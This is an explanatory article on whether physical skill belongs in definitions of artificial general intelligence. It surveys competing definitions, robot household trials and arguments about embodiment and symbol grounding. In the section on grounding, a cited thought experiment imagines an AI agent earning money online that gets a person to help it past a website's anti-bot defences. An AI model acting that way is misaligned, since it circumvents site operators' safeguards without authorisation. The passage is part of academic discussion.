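# Do perception and dexterity count as requirements for artificial general intelligence?

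## What it means to call physical skill a requirement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose abilities match or exceed those of a capable human across a wide range of tasks. Definitions differ on whether that range includes physical tasks. Some require a system that can judge distances, understand a three-dimensional scene and handle objects, while others require only desk work. This difference mattered little when AI did both kinds of work poorly, but it had become important by late 2026 because AI had progressed much further in desk work than in handling objects.

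On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

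Two months earlier, the Californian robot maker Figure had published trials of its humanoid robots in 30 homes the robots had never entered. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and finished the job in 56% of trials (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported 237 successes in 420 attempts (*Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, 2026). If failures are independent, a robot would complete three such chores in a row about 18% of the time.

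No robot can yet be relied on to do the chores of an unfamiliar home by itself, although companies do offer household help. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home cleaning service. Another robot maker, 1X, takes orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated jobs.

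This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa, is called Moravec's paradox, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains. Some observers wondered whether the Riemann proof marked the beginning of superintelligence, according to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). Whether machines' trouble making beds counts against that reading depends on what it means to call physical skill a requirement.

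### Four claims under one word

People who call physical skill a requirement for AGI may be making a claim about what the term means, about the nature of minds, about engineering or about testing. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and an observation could refute any one without refuting the others.

According to the definition claim, the term AGI covers physical tasks, so a system with no manual skill does not qualify, however well it reasons. Early usage supports this. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that the term first meant an autonomous computer that could do anything a human could, including making coffee and fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer.

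The definition claim would be false as a description of usage if the people who build, study and regulate these systems judged them by criteria that include no physical task. According to Science News, this is already roughly the case, so the claim is weak as a description of how people now use the term. It can still stand as a proposal about how they ought to use it. Observations can't refute a proposal, so it has to be judged by whether the resulting category is useful. A shift in usage would provide no evidence about minds, training methods or tests, so it would not refute the other claims.

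The necessity claim is that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body, even at tasks that need no hands. A single system would refute it by matching capable people across the whole range of non-physical work, including subjects new to it, without ever having had a body, real or simulated. Even then, bodies could still be the practical route to AGI, for example if that system cost a hundred times as much as a rival that learned through robots. Manual skill could also still be a good sign of intelligence. A definition of AGI that includes physical tasks could still be used, but it would exclude this very capable system.

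The Riemann proof falls well short of such a counterexample, because it is one result in one subject and a human mathematician guided the work. It does show that a system without hands can contribute to the hardest kind of mathematics.

A developer who thinks that minds need no bodies can still invest in robots, believing that learning through a body is the quickest or cheapest way to reach AGI. This route claim is a forecast about engineering. Two teams with equal budgets could test it, each ending up with a system that controls the same model of robot. One team would spend its money on letting the robot practise, while the other would spend it on text, video and recordings of people, and connect the robot only at the end. If the second team reached AGI well ahead of the first, the route claim would be false. The necessity claim could still be true, since both systems had bodies by the time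 they were general. The result also wouldn't change the definition of AGI or the value of manual skill as evidence.

Nobody has run that contest for general intelligence, but robot makers have run smaller versions of it for household tasks, with mixed results. In a 2025 experiment, the start-up Physical Intelligence trained several versions of its π0.5 model, each with one kind of data left out. Without web data, such as captioned pictures and questions with answers, the rate at which the robot followed instructions in situations unlike its training fell from 94% to 80%. Leaving out data from other robots that had worked in many other homes had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 33%.

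Figure's trials favour learning from people instead. Robots trained only on data for the three chores succeeded in 9% of attempts. With the chore data and other training conditions held constant, the success rate was 56% for robots that first had broad training, or pretraining, on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour. A system that learns from Index draws on people's physical experience rather than its own. Figure's *Project Go-Big* goes further, reporting that a robot learned to find its way through cluttered homes on spoken command without any robot demonstrations. These are companies' own results on chores and walking. They are evidence about how to make a better household robot, and the same methods may or may not produce a general intelligence.

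The evidence claim is that physical skill is a good sign of general intelligence, whether or not it belongs in the definition. Its best-known form is the coffee test, which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Under this test, AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Such a test gives good evidence to the extent that general systems pass it far more often than narrow ones. A robot that could make coffee, fold laundry and mend taps in any house, but could not learn a card game, plan a journey or do anything else outside manual work, would therefore refute the evidence claim. It would not refute the definition claim, because one required ability need not be a sign of the others. Nor would it refute the necessity and route claims, since a body might be needed for general intelligence, or be the best way to it, without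 being enough.

Crude versions of the evidence claim have already failed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot performance for the research group Epoch AI, describes factory arms that weld the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, an Amazon warehouse arm called Vulcan that handles anything from books to bags of sweets, and a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. Nobody considers these machines generally intelligent. Most robots have yet to show transfer, the ability to carry a skill over to new objects, rooms and tasks. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the most advanced robots trained on human demonstrations can do complex tasks they have seen before but will very probably fail at anything else.

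A defender of the evidence claim should therefore rest it on unfamiliar settings, such as the stranger's home specified in the coffee test. But if the test works because it detects adaptation to the unfamiliar, a test of adaptation that requires no physical skill might work just as well, and it is harder to argue for physical skill in particular.

Failing the coffee test is weaker evidence about general intelligence than passing it. A system might drop the pot because it lacks general intelligence, has never practised with that arm, or has a poor arm.

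### Having a body and being able to control one

A robot can have an excellent body and control it badly. NEO's hands have artificial tendons, touch sensors and force control, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores, as Vargas (2026) noted in *Home robots can already walk*. If a remote operator takes over and finishes the job with the same hands, the operator has supplied the control the robot lacked.

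Software can also learn to control movement before it has a physical body. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure trained one layer of its earlier Helix 02 system entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, and then transferred it directly to real robots.

The distinction affects each of the four claims differently. A definition of AGI can sensibly require control without possession. A model in a data centre with no robot attached would meet that requirement if it could operate one once connected, much as a person who owns no car may still be able to drive. The necessity claim is about possession, since it holds that a mind must have a body, or must once have had one. The route claim is about possession during training. Under the evidence claim, the system must have a body for at least the length of the test, because nobody can observe manual skill in a system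 that has nothing to move.

"Could operate one once connected" doesn't specify how much practice the system may have first. Controlling an unfamiliar robot on the first attempt is a far stronger ability than learning to control it over a month, and two people who agree that AGI requires control may have different abilities in mind.

### How a robot senses and acts

When a robot folds a towel, perception and action form a loop. The robot looks at the towel and pulls a corner, which changes what its cameras see, so it has to keep looking and correcting its movement until the towel is folded. A program that answers one question about one photograph never has to respond to the effects of its own actions.

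Part of the difficulty comes from the number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways a mechanism can move. A door hinge has one. An object floating in space has six, three for shifting and three for turning. NEO's newest hand has 25, according to *Робот NEO от 1X получил новые суперчувствительные кисти с 25 степенями свободы* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The controller has to coordinate them while the towel slips and sags.

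A policy is a learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. One policy in Helix 02 takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips, and data on the robot's posture. It outputs commands for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.

Engineers train a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations, such as those of a person steering the robot remotely to fold towels. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, with rewards for success, so movements that lead to a folded towel become more likely. Trial and error on real machines is slow and breaks things, so much of it takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings in which thousands of copies can practise at once.

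A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and responds in text. It can identify the towel and explain how to fold it, but it has no output that moves a finger. Developers often extend such a model to produce movements. Figure started Helix 02 from a ready-made vision-language model but built Helix 2.5, the system in the 30-home trials, from random starting values and pretrained it on Index alone, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

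The usual measure of physical skill is the success rate, the share of attempts in which a robot completes the task under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the rate. In Figure's trials, tidying a living room meant putting away every one of 13 to 15 toys. Partial completion did not count as success, and a single safety intervention by a human made the attempt a failure, as 腾讯科技 reported. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, although the three chores were not. Figure's 56% success rate is probably more impressive than the 99.4% of the napkin-folding robot that Rivière and Denain describe, which handled only one simple, uniform item.

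## Definitions of AGI that include physical tasks and definitions that leave them out

Several of the best-known definitions of AGI refer to "operations", "work" or "cognitive" tasks without mentioning the body, so readers have to judge from those words whether manual skill counts.

### Early definitions and OpenAI's charter

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine definitions of AGI, traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud described AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Many of those phases involve physical work, where a system that could only operate a computer would be no use. But the definition could also be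 read as leaving manual skill out, because a welder's job arguably needs a human intelligence only for planning and judgement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud without the words "industrial or military", which removes the most physical part of the definition.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, and suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel that appeared in 2007. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and Morris and colleagues take this to exclude physical tasks. A definition limited to cognitive tasks was therefore in circulation long before chatbots worked, which complicates the usual account that the term first meant a machine that could do anything and narrowed as robotics fell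 behind.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Whether a system needs manual skill to meet this definition depends on how much valuable work is physical and on how one measures value. Suppose desk work made up 40% of hours worked but earned 60% of wages. A system that beat people at every desk task and could do nothing else would be an AGI if value were measured in wages, but not if it were measured in hours.

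Morris and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's charter might imply robotics, but they think the company's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 suggests that it did not intend this. The closure is weak evidence, because a company can stop working on part of a goal when progress is slow and still consider it part of the goal. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), and few people would use "smart" to describe a manual skill such as plastering. In 2026 the company published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

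### Definitions based on human abilities

Morris and colleagues recommend that definitions of AGI cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and leave out physical tasks. They consider physical ability something that makes a system more general but not a "necessary prerequisite" for AGI. They also allow that a system might need a body to learn some of what cognitive tasks require. They therefore reject the definition claim and take no side on the necessity and route claims.

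"Levels of AGI" counts physical abilities toward a system's generality, but its rating scheme doesn't quite match this principle. The scheme grades systems by performance and generality. A "Competent AGI", for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The column for general systems covers only "non-physical tasks", so learning to cook and mend furniture wouldn't improve a model's rating.

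*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten cognitive domains, each worth 10% of the total, based on a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Two of the domains are visual and auditory processing. A third, speed, includes reaction time and the ability to move a pointer such as a virtual mouse quickly and accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

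The dependence of physical tasks on hardware justifies ignoring a broken gripper, but not clumsiness, which is a failure of control. Hendrycks and colleagues test what a system can do with images without treating visual processing as a property of the camera. They could have handled movement the same way, by testing every system on the same good robot. A better reason for the exclusion is practical, since they want anyone to be able to carry out the assessment, and most people can question a chatbot but don't own a robot hand.

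Burnell and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the earlier Google DeepMind one, including Legg, bring some physical abilities back into the definition. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties and list the abilities that belong to each. Perception includes depth perception, the ability to identify how far away objects are. Generation, which covers every kind of output from text to movement, includes motor control, meaning control of "a body or robotic actuators". They say touch could help a system designed for cooking or manufacturing, but do not discuss it in detail because its importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear to them. A footnote adds that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

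The resulting taxonomy includes motor control but hardly any touch. This makes it awkward to use for testing manual skill, since people rely on touch to tell whether an object is slipping.

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, has a broader definition than any of these. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Taken literally, "any skill" includes physical skills such as juggling and plastering, although ARC Prize's latest test consists entirely of computer games.

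### Practical tests

Other people have tried to settle the matter with tasks. Wozniak's coffee test dates from 2010, according to Morris and colleagues, and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus extended it in May 2022. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not achieve AGI by 2029. He defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He then proposed five tests:

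- following a film
- understanding a novel
- working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form

Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) restated the third as cooking in "any old random kitchen" after Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake.

Only the cooking test requires a body, and Musk needed just three of the five to win, so a system could have won the bet without cooking. By December 2024, Marcus had dropped the cooking test. In the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem lists the ten tasks in a newer bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They include learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and a system could attempt all of them at a computer.

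The forecasting site Metaculus includes a physical requirement in its long-running question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To qualify, a single system must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, and pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. The system is allowed suitable actuators, so the assembly task tests how well it controls them. In early December 2026, the estimate from about 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. People who quote that date as a forecast of human-level reasoning overlook the assembly task, which might be the last requirement AI meets.

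### One system judged by each definition

A system that gets a perfect score on every task a person can do at a computer but cannot control any robot would count as AGI under some definitions and not under others.

| Definition or test | Verdict | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Probably fails | Industrial and military operations include work away from a computer |
| Legg and Goertzel | Qualifies | Only cognitive tasks count |
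| OpenAI's charter | Depends | Whether desk work is most of the economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues | Qualifies | Only non-physical tasks count in the ratings |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Qualifies, with 100% | Motor skill and touch carry no marks |
| Burnell and colleagues | Depends | How evaluators combine motor control with other abilities |
| ARC Prize | Fails, unless it could learn manual skills efficiently | "Any skill" includes manual skills |
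| Wozniak's coffee test | Fails | It cannot make the coffee |
| Marcus's five tests | Passes four, enough to win the bet | Three are enough |
| The Marcus and Brundage tasks | Passes all ten | No task is physical |
| Metaculus | Fails | It cannot assemble the model car |

Burnell and colleagues let the evaluator decide how to combine scores, and the verdict on the imaginary system depends on that choice. They divide generation into text, audio, action and thought, and motor control is one of three parts of action. If the four kinds of output had equal weight, and the three parts of action did too, motor control would make up a twelfth of the generation score. The imaginary system would then score about 92% for generation, which would probably beat most people in the human comparison group. If the evaluator instead required a human-level result on each listed ability, the system would fail.

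ARC Prize defines AGI by the ability to acquire skills, so a system that cannot control a robot now could still qualify, depending on whether it could learn to and how quickly.

### The 2026 dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that somewhat resembles this imaginary system. It works inside ordinary software, filling in forms, editing spreadsheets and building websites, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. He believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra can create an animated car transmission in design software, but people who expect an AGI to be able to fix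 a car would also want it to install a real one.

Few of the critics made that complaint. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. If physical tasks count, he is right, because an eight-year-old can tie a shoelace. But Walsh was doubting that Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and his point holds only if there are mental tasks it cannot do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to OpenAI's definitions, arguing that the charter ranks economic productivity above other things of value, such as care and ethical judgement, and that "smarter" is too vague to measure.

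ARC Prize had the most detailed evidence. On its ARC-AGI-3 test, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. With its reasoning preserved and at its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. That objection is about the narrowness of the test, and a harder test of the same kind, such as one that asked for original inventions, could address it without a robot.

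In his first reaction, which gleem and others discuss, Marcus thought Astra was a genuine advance but doubted that it would be robust, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Those could include physical tasks, but he then asked whether Astra could make progress on the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had provided neither evidence nor definitions. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goal towards superintelligence. Forrester defines AGI as a kind of software, so its side of the argument doesn't concern bodies either.

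Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had raised the physical objection in July, when he pointed to robots and house cats in a reply to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. LeCun has argued for years that AI understands the physical world less well than a cat does. A cat would fail every test in the table, so the comparison can't serve as a rival definition of AGI. It is more persuasive as an objection to the word "general", since a system that lacks a competence found in every healthy cat has a large gap in its abilities, however good it is at mathematics. Someone who uses AGI to mean cognitive ability alone can accept this and still say the gap lies outside the definition, but only if the cat's competence is purely physical. If cats also understand objects and causes in ways that AI doesn't, the gap is cognitive and falls within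 that definition.

### Whether leaving out physical tasks moved the goal

Critics of the narrower definitions suspect that people dropped physical tasks from AGI because machines were bad at them. Some evidence supports this. In the paragraph where they recommend leaving physical tasks out, Morris and colleagues observe that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities. That is true, but it describes current technology and is irrelevant to what general intelligence is. AI companies also have a commercial reason to prefer definitions that a computer program can satisfy.

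In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse others of redefining AGI, and they mention commercial incentives. They object that recent claims replace flexibility and reliability in new situations with high scores on standard tests. This objection does not depend on AGI ever having been defined to include physical tasks.

The suspicion that definitions leave out physical tasks to make current AI look better fits some of them badly. Legg and Goertzel were writing about cognitive tasks when AI was poor at those too. If Hendrycks and colleagues had wanted to flatter the models of 2025, they probably would not have included long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero, or arrived at a total for GPT-5 of only 57%. Their co-authors include Marcus, who often criticizes AI companies. Burnell and colleagues added motor control to their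 taxonomy while robots were still well behind humans.

So the field probably did not narrow the term just to suit its products. The complaint is stronger against someone who announces AGI under one definition and invokes the consequences of another. Franzen presents Astra's launch using the charter's definition, which is about most economically valuable work. A company that relies on that definition has to show either that desk work makes up most of that work or that its model can do much of the rest. Astra's results in spreadsheets, design software and games don't establish either.

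### Whether including them confuses intelligence with equipment

The opposite complaint is that a physical test measures the robot's hardware as much as the AI's intelligence. Under one of Marcus's newsletters, a reader objected that AGI could fail his cooking test because it arrived before anyone had built a dexterous enough robot. Marcus would then win the bet even though AGI existed.

A tester could answer much of this objection by first having a person operate the robot remotely. If the person can make coffee using only its arms and cameras, the equipment is good enough, and the AI can then try the task with the same robot. If the AI failed, the cause would be how it controlled the robot. The comparison is fair only if the person and the AI have had similar time to practise.

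Some researchers think control is irrelevant as well. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI was already generally intelligent. They answered critics who insist on a body, in a passage quoted in comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that motor capabilities are "separable from general intelligence" and that the demand for a body reflects a bias towards humans. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment about an AI agent in a digital environment.

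Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues had defined AGI by reference to humans, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Story suggests that motor control is one of humans' core cognitive abilities. If so, the alien is intelligent but does not have AGI by their definition. Will Conner added that Hawking, unlike a brain in a vat, was an embodied human being, and that being intelligent may differ from being generally intelligent.

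Story's reply shows that the argument depends on whether motor control is cognitive. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it from the mind's capabilities, while Burnell and colleagues include it. Controlling a hand involves perception, prediction and learning, which everyone in this debate counts as cognitive, so Burnell and colleagues seem closer to the truth. But that doesn't make motor control necessary for general intelligence, because a generally intelligent being can lack some cognitive abilities, as a blind person lacks sight.

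People with severe paralysis are a test case for any definition of AGI that includes physical tasks. Someone who cannot move their arms would fail the coffee test, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Lending them a robot, as in the remote-operation test, would help only those who have some way to control it. A definition could instead compare machines with typical people, so that no individual has to pass, but its defenders would then have to explain why a machine must have an ability that a generally intelligent person can lack.

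A definition of AGI that includes physical tasks is easier to defend as a description of the work a machine can do than as a description of its intelligence. An employer who needs a cook can reasonably require working hands, from a person or a machine, without implying anything about the intelligence of applicants who lack them. Gubrud's "operations" and OpenAI's "economically valuable work" both fit this use of the term. By that standard, a machine that cannot cook or weld lacks some of the required abilities, however intelligent it may be.

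## The argument that thinking depends on having a body

The usual argument for the necessity claim, that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence needs concepts that mean something to the system that uses them.
2. Concepts have such meaning only through grounding, a link between the system's internal symbols and the things they stand for.
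3. Grounding requires sensing the world and acting on it through a body.
4. So general intelligence needs a body.

The conclusion follows from the premises as long as "meaning" and "body" keep the same sense throughout. But the premises come from different writers, some of whom would not accept the whole argument.

### Where the premises come from

The premise that meaning needs grounding comes mainly from the psychologist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry defines unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that adding all of Chinese literature would not help. A program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, because its output has meaning only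 for the people who read it.

In Harnad's proposed solution, a system first stores copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sense organs, which allow it to tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to that category. Once a few names are grounded this way, the system can learn others through language. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight. On this account, only a basic vocabulary requires direct contact with the world. The size of that vocabulary affects how much bodily experience a mind would need, but how large it must be is an open question.

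Harnad's paper supports the full argument less than its fame suggests. A footnote limits the grounding problem to models of the human mind. If symbols alone produced all the performance that AI researchers wanted, Harnad saw no reason to require that the symbols have meaning of their own, though he thought grounding might improve performance in robotics and machine vision. Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, so applying the argument to AGI requires a separate reason to believe that general intelligence needs meaningful concepts. Harnad also set motor skill aside, assuming that his account of the senses would extend to movement.

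The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also connected meaning to the body. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that rule-based programs fell short of human intelligence because they had no basis in experience (Rafiee and Sutton, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Dreyfus later turned to the problem of relevance. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and he thought a creature's body and needs determine which resemblances matter to it. For example, a tree stump's resemblance to a chair matters to a creature that sits.

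The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones, according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026). For example, people treat understanding as grasping, time as movement through space, and "more" as a pile getting higher. If they are right, a body contributes even to thinking about things that nobody can touch. But this is a theory about where human concepts came from, and another kind of mind might arrive at useful concepts in another way.

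In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë made a similar case about perception. They proposed that seeing is a skill, the mastery of rules by which sensations change with movement. When the eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts in a predictable way. When the body moves forward, the image expands. Sounds follow different rules, since they change when the head turns but not when the eyes do. O'Regan and Noë thought that seeing differs from hearing because of these differences in the rules.

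They illustrated the idea with engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* when a sea monster scrambles the cables. By pressing buttons and watching how the dials respond, the engineers can work out which lever moves the vessel and which light belongs to which sensor. This requires the controls to respond consistently, but the engineers could have learned the same rules from a good simulation of the vessel. The example therefore supports the need for action more strongly than the need for a physical body.

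The roboticist Rodney Brooks brought these ideas into engineering. His paper *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their control systems had no central model of the world and consisted of parallel parts that each linked perception directly to action. *Intelligence Without Reason*, published the same year, names embodiment and "situatedness", which means working directly in a real environment, as the two cornerstones of his approach.

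Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents in real environments by using operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and need less expertise. He considered robotics neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. The most capable AI agents of 2026 work in software, so his advice has held up well as a research strategy. The agents' success doesn't settle whether their symbols mean anything to them.

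### Whether grounding needs a body

The most disputed premise is that grounding requires a body, partly because people use "grounding" to mean different things. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five kinds, two of which matter most here. Sensorimotor grounding links the word "football" to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the feel of a kick. Referential grounding links the word to actual footballs. People who argue that a body is necessary usually propose sensorimotor grounding as a way to achieve referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a stored image of a football is another representation, so something must also connect that image to actual footballs.

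They support this with a thought experiment about an implant that records everything a person senses and does. Scientists fit millions of babies with the implant and later train a neural network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of a life from the seconds before. The network would have very rich links between words, sights and movements, but it would have learned only from data that other beings had gathered, as a language model does. A system could therefore have sensorimotor grounding without having had a body, and the problem of reference would remain.

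Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a state inside a system refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system acquired or kept the state because that information helped it succeed. A language model's states can carry information about the world through text, because people who live in the world wrote it. Human knowledge of quarks and ancient cities also depends on long chains of instruments and testimony. Training can meet the second condition. When developers train a chatbot to answer accurately, it keeps the internal states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), argues that language models can meet both conditions without a body or any input besides text.

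Not everyone accepts this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding connects a representation directly to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog summary of their paper, wrote that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature although the thermometer understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they claim only that a model's states can refer, not that the model understands. But someone who holds that thinking depends on having a body could reply that general intelligence requires understanding as well as reference.

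That defence applies to robots too. If no causal connection to the world can produce understanding, the connections through a robot's cameras and fingers can't either. John Searle, the philosopher whose work inspired Harnad's dictionary, accepted this consequence. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating characters. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle held that neither the man nor the whole system would understand Chinese, even with cameras and microphones attached. Anyone who thinks robots could understand but language models can't has to explain what a body adds besides more causal connections.

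A body may matter because it changes what a system learns from. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model gains no new ability to refer to things when it is connected to a robot that carries out its commands. They see more promise in recent models that learn from images, joint positions and movements together, such as Physical Intelligence's π series. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. On this view, a body can contribute to meaning only if the system learns through it.

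Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California take a different approach in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They accept that intelligence needs grounding and deny that grounding needs a body. They treat intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience, and ask what each of these requires:

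- Motivation requires a way to rank some situations above others. The ranking must come from something outside the symbols, but human feedback can provide it.
- Prediction requires no grounding at all, as language models have demonstrated.
- An understanding of cause and effect requires acting and observing the results. The actions can take place in any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one.
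- Learning from experience requires a ranking of outcomes and a method of improvement. Programs have learned chess and Go at a superhuman level this way.

To show how these could work together, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It keeps notes in files, writes its own tools, sells software online and compares the returns from different kinds of work. A cooperative person follows its instructions when it needs to transfer money or get past a website's defences against bots. The agent therefore sometimes relies on a human body, which makes this a less clear example of thinking without one than it first appears. Still, the person contributes no ideas and does nothing that takes much manual skill.

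Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent in a digital environment can be intelligent without any feel for physical objects, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. This leaves open whether such an agent can have general intelligence. One of the definitions they rely on requires success in "a wide range of environments", and people disagree about whether a range with no physical environments is wide enough for AGI. Their argument is stronger against the claim that thinking requires a body even for tasks that need no hands.

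They nevertheless expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a simulated world that is both complex and consistent is hard to build. They also think bodily experience may be the only practical way to learn how physical things behave. They therefore come close to accepting the route claim, that a body is the quickest or cheapest way to general intelligence, even though they reject the necessity claim.

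### Whether a simulated body is enough

Some people take a middle position, that a mind needs a body but a simulated one is enough. Ma and Narayanan attribute this view to Yann LeCun, who in 2022 proposed agents that learn how the world works inside physics simulations, and to Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that understanding language requires a body, though it can be virtual.

A simulated body supplies most of what the arguments above require. It lets an agent learn how its sensations change as it moves and test causes by intervening. But a simulation contains only what its makers put into it. An agent that has learned about towels from simulated cloth has learned how the programmers modeled cloth, and its concept of a towel may be wrong wherever that model is wrong.

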